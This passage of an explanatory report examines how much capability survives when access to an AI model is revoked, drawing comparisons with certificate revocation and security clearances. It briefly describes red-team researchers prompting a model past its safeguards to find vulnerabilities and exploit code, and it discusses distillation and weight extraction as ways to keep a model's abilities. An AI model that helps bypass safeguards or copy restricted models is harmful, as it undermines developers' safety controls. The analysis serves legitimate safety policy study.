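# Revoking access to AI capabilities after knowledge has transferred

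## What is being taken away when access to an AI model is revoked?

Revoking access means ending a person's, an organisation's or a computer system's permission or technical means to use something, as when an employer cancels a building pass. The company that runs an AI model usually does this by refusing further requests, either from one customer or from everybody. Developers and governments count on revocation as a safety control because it can shut off access, often within minutes, if a model or one of its users turns out to be dangerous. Its effect depends on how much the user has already obtained from the model.

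Suppose a programmer pays for a model that runs on its developer's servers and uses it every working day for a month to look for security flaws in a payroll system. The developer then closes her account, and she can no longer send the model questions. Her laptop still holds the scripts the model wrote for her, a few hundred saved conversations, and a list of eleven flaws with a note on how each one works. She has also learned a new way of looking for flaws and confirmed her suspicion that payroll systems of this kind have them.

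When a developer revokes a user's access to a model, she loses both permission to use it and the technical means of using it, since the servers now reject her requests. Users usually lose both together, but they can lose one without the other. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model that the company had released three days earlier. The order did not bar American customers, but they lost the technical means too. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. An employee whose firm bars her from a model can likewise lose permission but keep the technical means, if an internal tool still passes her requests to the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company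 Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, warned that companies may have to control all such paths, including autonomous agents and requests sent from one program to another, as well as direct log-ins.

Capability, as distinct from access, is what the programmer can actually get done. Her *residual capability* is what she can still do after her access ends because of what she learned, kept or copied while she had it. A *substitute* is another model, tool or teacher that supplies some of the lost capability after the cut-off. We can distinguish the two by comparing her with an equally skilled colleague who never had an account, when both can use whatever models and tools are still available. Her residual capability is whatever she can do that the colleague can't, while anything both can do thanks to another model comes from a substitute. A developer has some influence over residual capability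 because it decides whom to admit and for how long, but it has very little over a rival's model.

### Three kinds of access

The programmer had *hosted access*: the model ran on servers controlled by the developer or its cloud partner, which could refuse any request. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a host can do. It can block particular users, or everyone outside an approved list. It can also cap the number of prompts per hour, filter outputs, reduce how much text the model takes into account, remove tools such as web browsing, or prohibit whole categories of use. The most drastic options are to pull the model from the market, cut power to the servers or destroy the model's files. Companies have sometimes withdrawn models quickly, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta did with its model Galactica after three days.

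A host can also restore access selectively. In June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of approved organisations first. The following week it lifted the controls on Fable 5, 18 days after Anthropic had pulled it (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic reopened its own services on 1 July and had to re-enable the model separately on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms.

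Anyone who holds a copy of a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without the developer, whether the developer published the weights or a thief took them. The developer then has no server at which to refuse a request. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their scheme, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" there, and they treat theft of the weights as the same loss of control. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes some locks for local copies, including time-limited licence keys and models that perform well only when the user supplies a secret key. Shevlane expects such methods to be less secure than control at the server, and the developer cannot watch what a user does with a local copy. A court can order someone to delete the weights, but it will have trouble establishing that no copy remains.

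*Insider knowledge* is knowledge of how a model is built, including which data went into it and which training methods worked or failed. Part of it is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to write down. An employer can close an insider's accounts and take back the laptop, but it cannot physically remove what the insider knows. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign-national employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. An engineer among them who had helped to train Fable 5 would have lost access to the model on Friday evening but kept all their knowledge of how it was trained.

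Developers can do more in advance by limiting who has access to the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), recommends giving staff access only if, and only for as long as, they need it. This reduces the number of people who could leave with a copy. It does less to contain know-how, because the people who train the model need it to do their jobs.

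### How capability persists

Capability can persist after access is revoked by four routes, the most ordinary of which is learning. Shah and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Kumar and others (2023) in which practising with GPT-4, an OpenAI model, significantly improved people's performance on maths problems from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Measuring how much of such a gain lasts requires experiments that take the assistant away.

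Users also keep files and findings, such as code, reports and lists of software flaws. The June order grew out of one such finding. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, and they wrote a report on the results. The model had identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. After customers lost access to the model, Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the report and its evidence. Anthropic described the flaws it had seen demonstrated as minor and already known, so the report was probably of little use to an attacker. If the flaws had been serious and new, switching off the model would not have made the report any less useful to whoever held it.

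A third route is to train another model on the outputs, a technique called *distillation*. A company that has saved a hundred thousand answers from a hosted model can use them to train a smaller model of its own, then run that model for as long as it likes. Shah and colleagues think distillation might let a bad actor recreate a model, though they add that the original model's refusals could keep dangerous capabilities out of the copy. They also cite Carlini and others (2024), who showed that an attacker can recover a model's approximate weights, or details of its design, by sending it enough queries.

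Finally, the user knows that the task can be done. This knowledge requires no file and hardly any learning, but it can save a great deal of work. The programmer who has seen eleven flaws in one payroll system will keep searching the next one, while someone without that experience might give up after a week of finding nothing. Anthropic had the same advantage when it checked whether weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, because its staff already knew the flaws existed.

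In that check, less capable models also worked as substitutes. Several, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic's other models had stayed available throughout, so the shut-off seems to have taken away almost nothing for this one task. However, Anthropic was not neutral, having objected to the order on the evening it arrived, and its test covered only one report. The result does not extend to harder work, where Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above every other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

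### Closing an interface and taking back information

Much of the current thinking about hosted access follows Shevlane's 2022 argument. AI researchers were then debating "publication norms", or which models, code and results a laboratory should share or withhold. Shevlane thought this left out an important option. A trained model is both a file that people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool that they can use. A developer can hand over the file, or keep it and let people use the tool within set limits. Shevlane called the second option *structured access*.

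Shevlane argues that a hospital can disclose some facts about a patient and withhold others, but a weapon blueprint or a piece of software is "how to" information, and the same information serves good and bad uses. He could find no level of disclosure that would give the recipient enough knowledge for the good uses only. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that researchers at Microsoft published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive outputs. Users either couldn't generate any text or found a replacement for the missing code online and had a fully working chatbot.

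Disclosure has two further drawbacks in his account. First, a developer cannot take back information it has shared. This matters because the effects of a new technology are hard to predict and depend on things that change after release, such as what other technologies people can combine with it. Second, recipients can pass the information on to people the developer would never have approved. An interface avoids both problems because the developer can require a log-in, monitor use, shut out users who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

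This is convincing for the model itself, but an interface also discloses information with each answer. Shevlane acknowledges part of this problem when he notes that users can train a new model on the outputs, and he suggests query quotas as a check. But his objections to disclosure also apply in full to the answers themselves. When a user gets instructions for a procedure from a hosted model, those instructions are "how to" information that the developer cannot take back and the user can forward to anyone.

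An example that Shevlane uses for another purpose shows that revoking access to a model doesn't take back its outputs. DeepMind gave biologists predictions about protein structures of the COVID-19 virus, made with its AlphaFold 2 model, without building an interface to the model. The biologists never had access that DeepMind could revoke, and they would have kept using the predictions even if DeepMind had deleted AlphaFold 2 the next day. Structured access therefore lets a developer withdraw the model, while a quota on queries only slows the rate at which users collect answers.

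### Needing the model every day, or needing it once

How much revoking access matters depends on what the user wants the model for. A fraudster who uses a model to hold thousands of conversations with victims needs it for every conversation, so losing access halts the operation until they find a substitute. Someone who wants a single dangerous design needs the model only until it produces the answer. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction when they match tools to threats, suggesting output filters against the spread of dangerous biological or chemical designs and limits on frequency of use against misinformation, where the harm grows with volume. A filter can stop a design before it leaves the server, but revoking access after the user has received it is too late.

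Many worrying projects take weeks or months. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) imagine a developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and they assume that a novice must spend more than two weeks on an attempt to have any chance of success. When its safeguards weaken, the developer allows itself one month to repair them or, in an extreme case, restrict access. In a simulation with example numbers, a technique for getting past all the safeguards suddenly became available, and the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, so a one-month response was quick enough. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that restricting access would probably come too late if a user could cause large-scale harm within a few days or with a small number of requests, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem.

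In their simulation of what happens when safeguards fail, Clymer and colleagues assume that a user's chance of success, *p*, grows at a rate that depends only on its current value and the assistant available, *A*, so d*p*/d*t* = *g*(*p*, *A*). The same assumption helps describe the capability that remains after a cut-off, since revoking access replaces *A* with no assistant but leaves *p* where it was.

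Suppose that a project takes 40 weeks unaided and 10 weeks with the model, and that progress is steady. If the developer cuts off access after 5 weeks, half the work is done and the other half takes 20 weeks unaided. The user finishes in week 25, which is 15 weeks later than with the model and 15 weeks sooner than without it. If the developer cuts off access after 9 weeks, the user finishes in week 13, only three weeks later than with the model. This example assumes that the user works no faster alone after the cut-off than at the start. A user who has learned from the model or finds a substitute will work faster, so the delay will be shorter.

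Judging revocation as a safety control therefore requires evidence of how much capability users keep when they lose access to a model, and how long the loss makes a difference before they finish the work anyway or find another model that can replace it.

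## Why has revoking digital certificates so often failed?

Revocation on the web has a long and well-measured history. When a browser opens a secure page, the site presents a digital certificate. The company that issued the certificate can revoke it if someone steals the matching secret key, but for years most browsers accepted revoked certificates.

A certificate is a public file in which an issuer, also called a certificate authority, states that a website controls a particular cryptographic key. The public half of the key appears in the certificate, and the site keeps the private half secret on its server. When a customer connects to her bank's website, the server uses the private half to prove that the certificate is its own, and the browser and server then encrypt everything they send each other. Before accepting the certificate, the browser checks the issuer's signature and the certificate's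 start and end dates. It should also check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.

A thief who copies a bank's private key can pose as the bank. The thief has to steer a customer's traffic to a machine he controls, for example by running the wireless network in a café, and then present the bank's certificate, which anyone can download. The customer's browser shows a secure connection to the bank, and she types in her password.

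### How word of a theft reaches the browser

Once the bank notices the theft, it asks the issuer to revoke the certificate. As APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains, the issuer does this by adding an entry to a separate record of certificates that nobody should accept any more. (APNIC is the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region.) The issuer can't recall the thief's copy of the file and doesn't alter it, so revocation takes effect only when a browser consults the record and refuses the connection. The browser is the *relying party*, the one that must check a credential and refuse it if it has been revoked.

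Issuers have published revocation records in two forms. One, the certificate revocation list, is a signed file with the serial numbers of all the unexpired certificates that the issuer has revoked. The browser downloads the list and looks for the serial number of the certificate it is checking. In April 2026 APNIC downloaded one such list from Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer. It held 1,562 serial numbers, and a browser could use a saved copy for nine days, so a certificate revoked on the first day might go unnoticed until the ninth.

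The alternative is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the browser sends the issuer one certificate's serial number and gets back a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". This uses much less data than a list, but the browser has to wait for the answer, and the issuer learns which site the visitor is opening. The answer may also be out of date, since browsers can save and reuse it, for seven days in APNIC's example.

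### Accepting a certificate when no answer comes

When a browser checks whether a certificate has been revoked, it sometimes gets no response, perhaps because the issuer's server is down. It can then refuse to open the page, which engineers call a hard-fail, or load the page as if the certificate were good, which they call a soft-fail.

*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) explains why most browser makers chose soft-fail. If one browser refuses a page that a rival browser opens, users will think the first browser is broken. The reputation of a browser that hard-fails therefore depends on servers that dozens of other companies run. Browser makers also worried that those servers would attract attacks, since taking one offline would block every site that used that issuer. Liu and colleagues favoured hard-failing and thought issuers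 could deal with this risk by spreading copies of their revocation data across many machines.

Soft-fail makes sense when the issuer's reply goes missing by accident, but it gives no protection against the thief in the café, who controls the customer's network and can block her browser's request to the issuer as easily as redirect her traffic. Some browser makers concluded that checking with the issuer during a website visit added no security.

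Engineers tried to improve these checks with "stapling", in which the website fetches the issuer's signed answer on whether its certificate is revoked in advance and sends it with the certificate. This saves time and keeps the visitor's identity from the issuer. However, a thief running a fake copy of the site has no reason to attach an answer saying that the certificate is revoked. An issuer can mark a certificate so that browsers must refuse it without a stapled answer, but few sites had adopted that option when Korzhitskii and Carlsson reviewed the available methods in *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021).

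### What researchers found when they tested it

Liu and colleagues examined how well site owners, issuers and browsers each carried out their role in revocation. They used 74 scans from October 2013 to March 2015, each covering every IPv4 address that might host a secure site. They found about 5.1 million valid certificates and, from October 2014, checked their revocation status daily.

By the end of the study period, issuers had revoked more than 8% of unexpired certificates. Most of those revocations followed Heartbleed, a software flaw disclosed in April 2014 that could expose servers' private keys. Before Heartbleed, the figure was just over 1%. Less than 1% of the certificates that sites were still using had been revoked, so owners who asked for a revocation had usually installed a replacement. But many owners never asked for one. A month after Heartbleed was announced, only about 13%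 of the sites that should have revoked their certificates had done so, according to earlier work cited by Liu and colleagues.

Researchers tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system on 244 cases with different arrangements of certificates. In its default settings, no browser both made all the checks and refused the page when a check got no response. Internet Explorer came closest. Firefox ignored revocation lists and used only OCSP. For a site's own certificate, Chrome requested the revocation status only if it was an "extended validation" certificate, for which the issuer investigates the owner more thoroughly. Chrome also used a short list that Google compiled and sent out in advance, but it contained just 0.35% of all revoked certificates. None of the phone browsers tested checked for revocation at all.

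Revocation has often failed partly because checking a certificate could mean downloading a long list of revoked ones before opening a page. The typical certificate pointed to a list of 51 kilobytes, and the largest list was 76 megabytes. Liu and colleagues also describe a vicious circle in which site owners argued that they didn't need to revoke certificates because browsers rarely checked, and browser makers argued that they didn't need to check because owners rarely revoked.

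Browsers had improved little by 2022. That March, APNIC's *What's going on with certificate revocation?* (2022) reported that when ordinary users' browsers were steered to a site with a revoked certificate, 79% of about 16.5 million connections over five days went ahead. *Revocation Speedrun* (Frieß, Schulmann and Waidner, 2023) found in live measurements from 2022 and 2023 that about 83% of the clients observed, including browsers, ignored revocation status. All the browsers studied still soft-failed, meaning they accepted a certificate when they couldn't get its revocation status. The researchers could also use stapling to make 35% of the clients that did check accept a revoked certificate.

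Frieß and colleagues also found that the earlier steps, detecting a fraudulent certificate and getting the issuer to revoke it, took 6.5 hours on average if the owner was watching the public logs in which issuers record new certificates. Most browsers would then ignore the revocation. These figures date from when browsers relied mainly on OCSP to check for revocation, and both that method and the browsers have changed since.

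### When an issuer holds back

Issuers have also delayed revocations because of the damage they would do. On 29 February 2020, Let's Encrypt discovered a bug in its software. Website owners can publish a record of which issuers may certify their sites, and the software had not always rechecked that record before issuing a certificate. The bug affected about 3 million certificates. Hardly any posed a security risk, but industry rules required Let's Encrypt to revoke them all by 5 March.

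Let's Encrypt revoked 1,711,396 of the certificates due for revocation, or 56%, by the deadline, according to its 2020 incident report. Nearly all of these had already been replaced or were not in use. Let's Encrypt left the other 1.3 million alone because websites were still using most of them. Its staff expected visitors who saw an error message to look up how to get rid of it. At the time, Google's top result for the Firefox version of the message told people to switch off OCSP checking, which detects revoked certificates. Let's Encrypt thought that few of those people would ever switch it back on, and that revoking the remaining certificates would therefore have made later revocations less effective.

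Over the following weeks Let's Encrypt revoked more certificates as their owners replaced them, and the rest had expired by 29 May. Korzhitskii and Carlsson, who happened to be tracking certificates due to expire that March, counted about 773,000 affected ones that Let's Encrypt revoked before they expired and 297,000 that it never revoked. Browsers therefore stopped accepting more than a quarter of this group only because the certificates expired. Let's Encrypt could wait partly because its certificates lasted only 90 days.

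DigiCert, another large issuer, had similar trouble in July 2024, when it had to revoke 83,267 certificates within 24 hours because of a flaw in how it had checked who controlled the sites. One customer obtained a court order against the revocation, and others told DigiCert that critical infrastructure depended on their certificates. The revocation took five days. In DigiCert's incident report, Rowley (2024) attributed much of the delay to customers who still replaced certificates by hand. Some customers had mistaken the warning email for a phishing attempt. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, has since revised its rules to press issuers to revoke on time and prepare for mass revocations, according to the newsletter publisher Feisty Duck (2025).

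### Sending lists ahead and shortening lifetimes

Mozilla has also dealt with much of the problem in the browser. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes a system, also called CRLite, that compresses the revocations for all publicly logged certificates into a file small enough to send to every user in advance. Firefox has used it on desktop computers since version 137, released in April 2025. The browser downloads about 300 kilobytes a day on average, updates its copy every 12 hours, and looks up each certificate on the user's own machine. Because the browser doesn't contact the issuer, a thief who controls the network can no longer defeat the check by blocking a request to the issuer, and the issuer doesn't learn which sites people visit.

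Most people use Chrome, though, and Google selects which revocations go on Chrome's list. Mozilla estimates that this list covers about 1% of revocations, or 35,000 of some 4 million. Mozilla objects that nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous cases, because issuers give no reason for about half of all revocations.

OCSP, meanwhile, is being phased out. Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes revocations only as lists. In *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, Aas (2025) gives privacy as the main reason and the resources needed to run the service as another. At its peak, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month.

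The industry has also started to rely less on revocation. About 15 years ago Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, proposed certificates that would last only a few days. An issuer that wanted to revoke one could, in words that APNIC quotes, "just stop renewing it". Since January 2026 any site can get a certificate from Let's Encrypt that lasts 160 hours, a little over six days. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, presents these short certificates as a way to depend less on an unreliable revocation system. They are optional, and in July 2026 the vast majority of Let's Encrypt's certificates still lasted 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Let's Encrypt will cut its maximum to 45 days by February 2028.

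Other issuers must also shorten the lifetimes of their certificates. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to reduce the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and 25 issuers voted in favour, five issuers abstained and nobody voted against. The maximum fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will drop to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029, according to the timetable in Encryption Consulting's *Stronger Security with TLS Certificates in 47-day Validity by 2029*.

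The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that revocation works only if several parties act, and they often don't, whereas browsers enforce end dates very reliably. The end date is written in the certificate, so the browser only has to compare it with the clock, and the certificate expires even if a revocation message never arrives.

### What a short lifetime saves

Suppose a thief copies a bank's private key on day 60 of a 398-day certificate. The bank finds out ten days later and switches to a new key with a new certificate. If browsers ignore revocation, they will accept the old certificate until day 398. The thief can then pose as the bank for 338 days, 328 of them after the bank discovers the theft.

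Now suppose that the bank uses six-day certificates, which its server renews automatically with the same key. The thief still has the ten days before anyone notices, because each renewal produces a fresh certificate for the stolen key. Once the bank changes the key, the last certificate for the old one has at most 160 hours to run. The shorter lifetime reduces the exposure after discovery from 328 days to under seven, which gives the thief less than 17 days in all.

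APNIC doubts that the planned cuts to certificate lifetimes will help much. It argues that attackers now do their damage in minutes or hours, so 45 days is hardly better than 90. This is a fair objection if the thief needs only one evening to collect passwords, but a short lifetime would do far more to hinder a fraudster who needs to impersonate the bank for weeks. APNIC also points out that an attacker may be able to use a stolen key to obtain a new certificate for a key of their own. Expiry then gives little protection, because it depends on the issuer refusing the attacker at renewal.

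### How far the comparison with AI goes

Certificates are an easy case for revocation, even though it has failed so often. A thief who steals a bank's certificate and private key still has both after the certificate is revoked, but can use them to pose as the bank only if other people's browsers accept them. Revocation has failed because owners didn't request it, issuers delayed it, and browsers didn't check for it, and engineers have been able to work on each of these problems.

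Hosted access to an AI model is easier to revoke than a certificate in one respect. The server that receives the requests also holds the record of who has permission, so the developer has to notify a few cloud partners at most, whereas a certificate issuer has to reach millions of browsers it does not control. The developer must still decide what its server should do when it cannot confirm a customer's permission, and answering anyway would bring back soft-fail. The developer would also face the kind of pressure that Let's Encrypt and DigiCert faced from customers whose services would break. Permission that expires unless the developer renews it would help for the same reason that short-lived certificates do, which makes expiring access a natural part of a deployment plan.

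Knowledge, by contrast, needs no relying party. The programmer with the list of eleven payroll flaws can use it without anyone checking whether she still has an account. The closest equivalent to revoking her list would be repairing the flaws, which would make the list useless against any repaired payroll system. That would depend on every company that runs the software installing the repair, much as revoking a certificate depends on every browser. She could still use her new way of looking for flaws on other software. She would also have kept that method if her account had been set to expire after a month, because expiry would have ended only her access to the model.

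## What does losing a security clearance take away?

A security clearance lets someone read classified information, which the US government restricts because disclosure could harm national security. Withdrawing the clearance stops the person from reading more, but they still remember what they have read. To keep that information secret, the government relies on having limited what they learned and on the threat of punishment if they reveal it.

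### How people gain and lose access

President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (1995) sets the main rules. Officials must first find an employee eligible for access, which is what people usually mean by having a clearance. Investigators look into her background, and officials apply common guidelines to decide whether giving her access is "clearly consistent" with national security. She must also sign a nondisclosure agreement.

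A security clearance makes an analyst eligible to read classified information, but doesn't by itself entitle her to read any of it. Someone authorised to hold the information must also decide that she needs it for her official work, a decision called "need-to-know". Agencies put their most sensitive work into special access programmes, or compartments, and the agency that creates one sets the procedure for admitting people. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies Soviet radar may therefore never hear about a tap on a Soviet telephone cable.

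The order also limits how long access lasts. Someone who temporarily joins a classified project gets access only to that project, and the access ends on a fixed date or at a fixed event. An employee can receive temporary access to a higher level of classified information for at most 180 days, and the agency must keep a written record of the specific information involved.

Most people lose access for innocent reasons, such as retiring or changing jobs, because agencies must end it when an employee no longer needs it. Others lose their eligibility because officials no longer trust them. In either case, security staff close the person's accounts, collect any documents and hold a debriefing to remind them of their duty of secrecy, but they don't try to remove what the person remembers.

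### Challenging a revocation

An employee who loses eligibility can ask for the reasons, reply in writing and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. The head of the agency can withhold any part of this process that would reveal secrets.

Courts have traditionally stayed out of these decisions. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine repair base, lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance, mainly because of his criminal record. He appealed to the board that reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Supreme Court ruled that the board had no authority to decide whether the Navy was right to deny the clearance. The Court described a clearance as a prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets, and thought outsiders lacked the expertise to second-guess it.

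The scope of this ruling is disputed. *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009) points out that the case began as a question about what Congress had intended in a statute, although officials often cite it to claim unchecked presidential power. The Court said that judges traditionally defer to the executive "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of a list of people that included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and the former secretary of state Antony Blinken, according to the ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). Trump said their access no longer served the national interest. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, also lost his clearance and sued, calling the decision "improper political retribution", as PBS News reported in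 *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance*.

In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore Mark Zaid's clearance while the case continued. Ali found that Zaid would probably be able to show that the government had retaliated against him for protected speech, according to Nonprofit Issues' *DC Court enjoins revocation of security clearance*. The government appealed, arguing that decisions about access belong to the executive. At a hearing in May 2026, its lawyer told the appeals court that judges could not review a revocation even if the president had based it on the person's race or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*.

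Blinken still knew the same secrets after the order, so losing his clearance could only keep him from seeing classified material in future. Zaid had more to lose because he needed access for his work. He said the revocation jeopardised his ability to represent clients in sensitive national security cases, and each new case could involve documents he had never seen. If anyone on the list was dangerous because of what they already knew, revoking their clearance would not have reduced that danger.

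### Secrecy duties that last for life

The nondisclosure agreement still binds people after they lose access. According to a government pamphlet reproduced by The Black Vault, putting the promise in a contract makes it easier for the government to take civil or administrative action against someone who breaks it. Intelligence employees may also have to submit their writing for "prepublication review", so the agency can check it for secrets before anyone else reads it.

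The Supreme Court upheld this requirement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he agreed to publish nothing about the agency without its approval, during his employment or afterwards. He signed a second secrecy agreement when he left in 1976. He then published *Decent Interval*, a book about the CIA in South Vietnam, without submitting it for review. For the purposes of the lawsuit, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information.

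The Court ruled against Snepp anyway, because he had promised to let the CIA check the book before publication. It imposed a "constructive trust" on his profits, so he had to hand them over to the government. He had already received about $60,000 in advances. The majority thought ordinary damages would deter nobody, since the harm from such a book is usually impossible to measure. Punitive damages would have required a trial in which the CIA might have had to reveal more secrets to prove its case.

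Three justices dissented. Justice Stevens argued that the book had not harmed the confidentiality the contract was meant to protect, and that neither the contract nor existing law authorised taking the profits. The majority relied partly on testimony from the CIA's director, Admiral Turner, that foreign sources had stopped working with the agency because of Snepp's book and others like it.

Taking an author's profits can deter people who want to publish openly and be paid for it, but it does little to stop someone who sells secrets privately to a foreign government. The main deterrent for that person is prison, which works only if they think they might get caught.

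### Ronald Pelton

Ronald Pelton worked for 14 years at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. A declassified NSA history released by the National Archives describes him as having a nearly photographic memory. He worked in the office that dealt with Soviet cipher systems and had written the manual describing them. He was building a house he couldn't afford, and he filed for bankruptcy in April 1979. He resigned that July and took no documents with him.

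Pelton first tried to sell his information to the journalist Jack Anderson, who published it but never paid him. On 14 and 15 January 1980, about six months after resigning, Pelton telephoned the Soviet embassy in Washington. *Agent details Pelton's sale of spy secrets* (Gertz, 1986) reports testimony that in the same month he gave the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, technical details of a secret listening device.

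Pelton later travelled to Vienna twice for longer questioning. In 1980 KGB officers interviewed him for about 44 hours, but they knew little about codes and learned less than they might have. In January 1983, three and a half years after he had lost access, the KGB sent a skilled interrogator, and Pelton told him nearly everything about his old job. He had originally asked for $400,000 but received $35,000 plus expenses.

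Among other secrets, he gave away Ivy Bells, an American tap on a Soviet undersea cable. The Soviets found the device with his help in 1981, and the United States abandoned the operation, according to Unredacted's *Not Quite Another Year of the Spy* (2013). He also revealed how the NSA was attacking Soviet ciphers. The NSA's director at the time called his disclosures "a virtual tutorial" on how the United States gathered intelligence from signals.

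The FBI caught Pelton because a KGB officer, Vitaly Yurchenko, defected in 1985. Yurchenko described a red-haired former NSA analyst who had contacted the Soviets in 1980, according to ClearanceJobs' *Notorious Spies* (2014). Investigators then matched Pelton's voice to recordings of his calls to the embassy. But Yurchenko went back to the Soviet Union in November, leaving the FBI without its witness. Two agents invited Pelton to a hotel room and played him the recordings. He thought they wanted to recruit him as a double agent, so he talked, and they arrested him that night.

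A jury convicted Pelton in 1986, and a judge sentenced him to three life terms plus ten years. To get the conviction, the NSA had to discuss Ivy Bells in open court, the kind of disclosure that had worried the Supreme Court in *Snepp*. The NSA then questioned Pelton from July to December about what he had told the Soviets. The interrogators had no documents to work from, so they tried a technique close to hypnosis to help him remember.

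The 1995 order added a rule that employees must consent to investigators checking their financial and foreign travel records, if there are grounds for suspicion, while they have access and for three years afterwards. This rule might have helped in Pelton's case. It would have covered his first trip to Vienna, but it would have expired about six months before the second, when he revealed much more.

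### How many spies acted after losing access

Pelton was unusual among known American spies. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 people who committed espionage-related offences between 1947 and 2015. Of these, 62 had no clearance when they began. Ten of the 62 relied on their own memory of classified information, two tried to sell documents they had kept, and one used his father's memory. These 13 are 6% of the 209. About three-quarters of the 209 either had a clearance when they began or worked with an accomplice who had access.

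This suggests that spies usually want current access, but it doesn't show how well deterrence works. The study covers only people the authorities identified, so we can't learn from it how many former employees were tempted but kept quiet. The count of 13 also omits people who began spying with a clearance and continued after losing it. One was Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force linguist who spied for East Germany. According to the NSA history, he defected after losing his clearance and kept working for East German intelligence.

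Losing access can also prompt someone to take files. Brian Orr, a computer engineer at an Air Force laboratory, lost his access in 2011 and then retired with sensitive data about the network that controls military satellites. He later sold it for $5,000 to an FBI agent posing as a representative of China.

### When secrets go stale

A former insider's knowledge often becomes less valuable with time. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, sold the Soviets cryptographic keys, the settings needed to read coded messages. The Navy kept changing the keys, and old ones were useless for decoding messages sent with new ones. After Walker retired in 1976, he needed Jerry Whitworth, a friend still in the Navy, to supply new keys. James Hall, a soldier in the Army who spied for East Germany, also became less useful to it during a year when he no longer worked for his intelligence unit.

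Pelton's knowledge stayed useful longer because much of it concerned how whole systems worked. Even very old information can be sold. Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer arrested by the FBI for spying in 1996, worried in prison that what he knew would become outdated. From 2006 he sent his son Nathaniel to meet Russian agents, who paid $47,000. Herbig explains that they wanted details from the mid-1990s that might help them find out who had betrayed Nicholson.

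### What carries over to users of an AI model

A host can limit in advance what even anonymous users learn by filtering answers and capping queries. Reserving a model for approved customers works much like a compartment for classified information.

But compartments only work if someone has sorted the secrets beforehand. A document about Ivy Bells belongs to a particular programme, while a general-purpose model can answer questions about payroll software and explosives in the same conversation, so the host has to judge each request as it arrives. Compartments also offer little protection against someone like Pelton, whose job required him to know a lot. A security researcher who needs a model's full hacking ability for legitimate work poses the same problem.

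AI users are much harder to deter. A developer can sue a business customer in the United States for breaking a contract, perhaps under trade-secret law as well. An anonymous user is hard to sue or prosecute, and one in a hostile country may be able to ignore an American court. Governments have this problem even with spies they can name. Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer who sold secrets from memory, evaded FBI surveillance and fled to the Soviet Union. The Americans arrested Carney in Berlin only in 1991, after the Wall had fallen. Prison is also a threat only to humans, so it cannot deter an AI agent that has learned secrets.

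Some information goes stale regardless of who holds it. A list of software flaws like the payroll programmer's loses value once companies repair the flaws, even for users nobody can identify. A developer that keeps records of conversations could tell software companies which flaws the model had revealed. Those records would give it an advantage over the NSA, which needed months of questioning to learn what Pelton had given away. A recipe for a poison, however, would work just as well ten years later.

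## What do departing employees keep, and what can the law hold back?

An engineer who resigns from a technology company loses access to its systems, as Pelton lost access to the NSA's. But she will usually go on to do similar work for another employer, and the law lets her use most of what she knows in her new job. What the law can stop her from using depends on whether she took files, remembers particular secrets or has simply become good at her work.

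### Files, secrets and skill

US law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because other people don't generally know it and can't readily find it out, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. In *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden says it thinks the weights of a leading AI model and the methods used to train it easily qualify.

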